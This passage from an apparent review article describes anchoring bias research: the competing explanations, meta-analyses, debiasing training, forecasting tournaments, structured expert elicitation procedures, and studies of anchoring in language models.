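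Bahník had earlier published evidence on the other side, in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016). Of about 600 participants, some were asked whether the average annual temperature in New York was above or below 102 degrees Fahrenheit, others were asked the same about −4 degrees, and the rest were given no anchor. They then estimated the average temperature in either winter or summer. The high anchor raised winter estimates from 29.5 degrees to 35.1 but did not change summer estimates, while the low anchor lowered summer estimates but not winter ones.

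Selective accessibility explains this well. Considering 102 degrees brings hot days to mind, and people asked about summer would have thought of hot days anyway. If they were adjusting too little from 102, their summer estimates should have gone up as well. In another experiment, the same anchor raised summer estimates from 82.2 to 85.5 when the first question was also about summer. Röseler and colleagues call the account falsified, which seems too strong given the size of these experiments, although direct searches for the one-sided recall of facts it predicts have had poor results.

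Listing reasons against the anchor could work even if the anchor had not already distorted people's thinking. It requires only that people's estimates go with the facts they have in mind, which Bahník's later experiment supports. If so, making people think of different facts should change their estimates. The remedy could also work if anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment. Someone working down from 40,000 marks who has just listed three reasons why cars cost less may no longer find 34,000 reasonable, and so continue to a lower figure.

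If selective accessibility explains anchoring, the anchor keeps people from thinking of half of the evidence, and listing reasons against the anchor brings that half to mind. The estimate should then settle roughly where it would have been with no anchor. If the anchor works in some other way, the listed reasons are just extra considerations on one side, and there is no particular reason to expect them to move the estimate back as far as the anchor moved it.

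### Pooling the studies

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, collects 2,601 results from the literature, 1,280 of which compare high and low anchors. The average gap was 0.825 standard deviations, and it stayed large after they allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings. The gap was smaller in studies that used incentives or debiasing interventions. But results varied enormously between studies, and sampling error accounts for only about 6 per cent of that variation.

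*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* instead reports one new experiment, in which 1,968 participants were given anchors and randomly assigned to conditions. Debiasing again reduced anchoring. Incentives had little or no effect, and *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version that combined the two projects, lists incentives as a point on which the two projects' results disagree.

A comparison across studies can go wrong here because experimenters who pay for accuracy may do other things differently too. The meta-analysis also found weaker anchoring with random numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the effect is 0.6 with random anchors and 0.9 with others, and that money makes no difference at all. If 80 per cent of the paid studies used random anchors but only 30 per cent of the unpaid ones did, the averages would be

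paid: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

unpaid: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81

Incentives would seem to have reduced anchoring by almost a fifth. Selective publication could create the same impression if studies in which a prize worked were easier to publish. Random assignment within a single experiment avoids confounding by differences between studies, and preregistration makes selective publication less likely. The metastudy is therefore better evidence on incentives, and its result agrees with that of Enke and colleagues, who paid large bonuses in Nairobi.

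The meta-analysis and the metastudy agree on debiasing, but both report it as a single category in their main findings, so it remains unclear how much better it is to list reasons than to read a warning. They disagree about the hint that accompanied the reasons in the garages and in the British survey, which was about which side of the anchor the truth was on. In the meta-analysis, anchoring was weaker when people knew this. In the metastudy, knowing it made little or no difference, which would mean that the reasons themselves produced most of the effect. But Simmons and colleagues had also assigned the hint at random, and in their experiment it lowered the index by more than a third, about as much as typing two reasons did in the survey.

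## Use in forecasting training and structured elicitation

Mussweiler and Strack told their car experts which number to argue against, and in which direction. A forecaster working alone has to notice that a number has influenced her, remember to argue against it, and work out which way it has probably pushed her. Some researchers have tried to train people to do this, while others have designed procedures for collecting estimates so that nobody has to remember to do it.

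### Training people to resist anchors

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, gave 238 people in Pittsburgh either a half-hour video or a computer game lasting about an hour. Each covered anchoring and two other biases that American intelligence agencies worry about. The video defined the biases, showed actors committing them and suggested remedies, such as considering other possible anchors and looking for contrary evidence. Players of the game had to make judgments as they tried to clear their employer of a crime. After each level they learned how biased their answers had been and practised on more questions.

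All participants took a test of anchoring before the training and another straight afterwards, and 192 of them took a third online 12 weeks later. On the second test, anchoring had fallen by 0.70 standard deviations among those who played the game and 0.80 among those who watched the video. After 12 weeks the reductions were still 0.63 and 0.66. The extra feedback and practice in the game therefore made no detectable difference to anchoring, although they helped with one of the other biases.

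There was no untrained group, so people might have improved just from taking the test repeatedly. Three of the same researchers later tested this in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020). They assigned 277 people in Boston to watch the video, play the game, watch another participant's game live on their own screen, or take a five-minute break. The group that took a break did no better on the second anchoring test than on the first. All three trained groups improved, and finished more than 0.7 standard deviations ahead of the untrained one. Repetition therefore probably doesn't explain the Pittsburgh results either, although this study had no follow-up test.

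It is less clear that the trainees' estimates got better. On most questions, Yoon and colleagues scored how far an answer had moved from the anchor towards the truth:

score = (estimate − anchor) / (truth − anchor)

Scores below 0 counted as 0, and scores above 1 counted as 1. On the Mississippi question, with a true length of 2,320 miles and an anchor of 1,200, an estimate of 1,760 scores 560 / 1,120 = 0.5. An estimate of 4,000 scores a perfect 1, though it misses by 1,680 miles instead of 560. A trainee who had learned only to move far from any number she was shown could therefore raise her score while becoming less accurate, as long as she moved in the right direction. On four of the 18 questions in each test, people also predicted how happy they would be in some situation, then predicted it again after thinking about their daily activities. These questions had no numerical anchor in the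 usual sense.

Neither study tested whether people had formed a habit. The test questions had the same structure as well-known anchoring problems, and trainees answered them either minutes after a lesson on anchoring or through a link from the researchers who had taught them. Someone who does well under those conditions may still not recognize a seller's asking price as an anchor when buying a house.

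In *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation through a Digital Game*, Lee, Dunbar and colleagues (2016) tested something closer to considering the opposite. Players took the role of an intelligence analyst. Before making an estimate, they saw a multiple-choice question asking whether the anchor was consistent with the right answer. Three of the four options were "no" with a possible reason. The game supplied the objections, whereas the car experts had to think of their own.

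Of the 301 students in the analysis, some played this game for up to an hour, some watched a 14-minute slideshow with the same content, and some did both. Neither the game nor the slideshow significantly reduced anchoring on its own. Students who did both were less anchored than those who only watched the slideshow, and four weeks later they were also less anchored than those who only played the game.

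This is weak evidence, though. Lee and colleagues used a single question per test, first about jellybeans in a jar, then pennies, then the water in a swimming pool. None had a known answer, so distance from the anchor was the only measure of success, and a wild guess would count as an improvement. They also had no untrained group, which makes it hard to tell the effect of training from that of switching from jellybeans to pennies.

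Training usually has smaller effects than the Boston study found. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, collected 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies they could pool, teaching reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations compared with a control group. This means the average trained student does better than about 60 per cent of untrained students, rather than the 50 per cent expected if training had no effect. The average covers many biases, so the effect on anchoring could be larger or smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and they too say it is uncertain whether the benefits carry over to decisions outside the classroom.

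### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments come closer to real work, because people spend months on questions that nobody can yet answer. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report on four tournaments run between 2011 and 2015 with funding from American intelligence. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. Throughout each tournament, participants estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date.

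The training took less than an hour. In the first year, one version taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. Another taught them to challenge their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. The team combined the two in the second year and added some political science in the third. By then the training's mnemonic acronym no longer had a letter for predictable biases, and its P stood for "post-mortem analysis", which means going back over past forecasts.

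Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If someone says 70 per cent and the event occurs, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones every year. The difference was largest in the second year, when trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and untrained forecasters 0.39, an improvement of 12 per cent, and smallest in the third, at 6 per cent.

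These are good results for an hour of training, and they lasted through months of forecasting without anyone prompting the forecasters on each question. But they don't show that the training reduced anchoring. Testing that would have required randomly assigning forecasters different numbers to see before they answered, and the experiment varied only the training.

Accuracy can improve while anchoring stays the same. Suppose a forecaster would put the chance of a coup at 20 per cent without seeing any other figure, and that any number she starts from pulls her estimate four-tenths of the way towards it. If she starts from a pundit's 60 per cent, she ends up at 36. If she has learned to start from the record of similar countries, which suggests 10 per cent, she ends up at 16. The anchoring effect is just as strong in both cases, but the second starting number is more useful.

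Some evidence suggests that the benefit of training came from comparison with similar cases. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and forecasts that relied on this comparison were the most accurate. However, the forecasters chose when to use each principle, so they may have compared cases mainly on questions where this was easy.

Choosing a comparison also requires judgment. Chang and colleagues give the example of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. About 4 per cent of countries had nuclear weapons at the time, about 13 per cent had nuclear, chemical or biological ones, and about 17 per cent of Middle Eastern countries did. An analyst who starts from only one of these figures could still adjust too little. Working out several gives her more than one starting point, and the differences between them show how uncertain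 the starting point is.

### Collecting estimates from experts

Organisations that need numbers from experts can build such precautions into the way they ask. Two well-known procedures for structured elicitation are the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) and the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance describes the Sheffield method and two others. In both SHELF and IDEA, experts make private judgments before any discussion, and give extreme values before a central one. In SHELF, the experts finally agree on a single probability distribution, while in IDEA they revise their answers privately and the organiser averages them.

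The steps might affect anchoring when, for example, a hospital asks four engineers how many months it will take to build a new wing and the contractor has promised 18 in its brochure.

The organiser first keeps the brochure away from the engineers. This step has the best experimental support, since people who never see an anchor can't be influenced by it, and those who have seen one struggle to correct for it even after a warning. If the engineers' estimates would otherwise average 30 months, and the brochure pulled them 40% of the way to 18, the average would fall to about 25.

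The organiser should still give the experts relevant evidence. SHELF provides this in a dossier, which here should include how long similar wings took to build. The contractor's promise is also evidence, because he knows things about the project that the engineers don't. The organiser can show them the promise after they have written down a first estimate, preferably with a note of how the contractor's earlier promises turned out.

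Next, each engineer writes down an estimate without seeing the others', to keep the first speaker from anchoring everyone else. Suppose the private estimates would be 30, 36, 22 and 32 months, which average 30. If the third engineer announced her 22 first and the others moved four-tenths of the way towards it, they would say 26.8, 30.4 and 28, and the group's average would drop to 26.8. Anchoring experiments make this plausible, but they mostly test people one at a time with a number from an experimenter, so any estimate of how much privacy helps a panel of experts is an extrapolation.

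The engineers write down the shortest and longest times they consider plausible before giving a best guess. If they started with a best guess, they might use it as an anchor and set both limits too close to it. Asking for the limits first avoids this and makes them think about both quick and slow projects before they settle on a number.

But an expert who gives upper and lower limits before her best guess could anchor on those limits. On the insufficient adjustment account, an engineer who has just written 48 months as her upper limit might start from there and come down too little. On the selective accessibility account, she would have delays on her mind. Asking for both limits should partly balance this out, though perhaps not if the second one has more influence. As far as anchoring is concerned, the case for asking for limits before the best guess therefore rests on reasoning. An organiser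 with enough experts could test it by asking half for the upper limit first and the other half for the lower, then comparing their best guesses.

The engineers then list an equal number of reasons why their best guess might be too low and why it might be too high. This differs from the experiments on considering the opposite, in which the researchers knew the anchor because they had supplied it. An organiser usually doesn't know what numbers the experts have in mind. If she asked only for reasons why the work might take longer, she would probably raise everyone's estimates, including those already too high.

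It is unclear whether listing reasons on both sides would reduce anchoring. If arguments shift estimates by the same amount whatever the anchor, as they seemed to in the experiment about Helmut Kohl, the two sides of a balanced list would cancel out and leave the anchor's effect unchanged. If instead the anchor has kept people from thinking of half the evidence, a balanced list should help, because only one side of it would be new to them. A two-sided list is safer when nobody knows which way the experts are biased, but it may reduce anchoring less than arguing against a known anchor.

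Finally, the engineers see one another's numbers and reasons, discuss them, and privately revise their own.

| Engineer | Shortest plausible | Longest plausible | First best guess | Revised best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 48 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 24 | 60 | 36 | 34 |
| C | 16 | 30 | 22 | 28 |
| D | 22 | 50 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 20.5 | 47 | 30 | 31 |

Engineer C had assumed that the ground survey was complete. She learns that it has barely begun and raises her estimate by six months. She would presumably raise her upper limit too. B learns that the contractor has already ordered the steel and subtracts two months from the estimate. The group's average is now 31 months.

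At this stage the engineers are deliberately showing each other anchors, but not every shift should be treated as a bias. Other people's estimates contain information, and averaging them with one's own is often sensible. In two further experiments, Yoon and colleagues spent a few minutes teaching people to average in this way, and they gave more weight to advice as a result. But C's revised figure of 28 doesn't show whether she used the information in the other three estimates or moved only because they were higher. It would help the organiser tell the difference if the engineers wrote down why they changed their minds. She can see how far each of them moved because they also recorded their first estimates.

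### Asking language models

Language models asked for prices or estimates respond unevenly to similar remedies. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models haggle over items from online classified adverts and told the seller to open with a high price. Warning the buyer about this tactic recovered between a sixth and a half of the buyer's loss, depending on the model (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 or Qwen2.5). QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less to the tactic than Qwen2.5 did, with or without the warning, whereas OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted it better than GPT-4o only with the warning. By contrast, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no reliable drop in bias when Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had larger reasoning budgets. But the larger budgets barely changed how much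 most of the models reasoned, so these results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (pieces of words) whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude averaged at most 620. QwQ also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training, and may simply be better at haggling. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five of Kraishan's anchoring questions, but only by about a tenth on average, which was just short of statistical significance. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. With random anchors, this cut the anchoring index of Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20, so such a prompt would need to be tested on each model it is used with.
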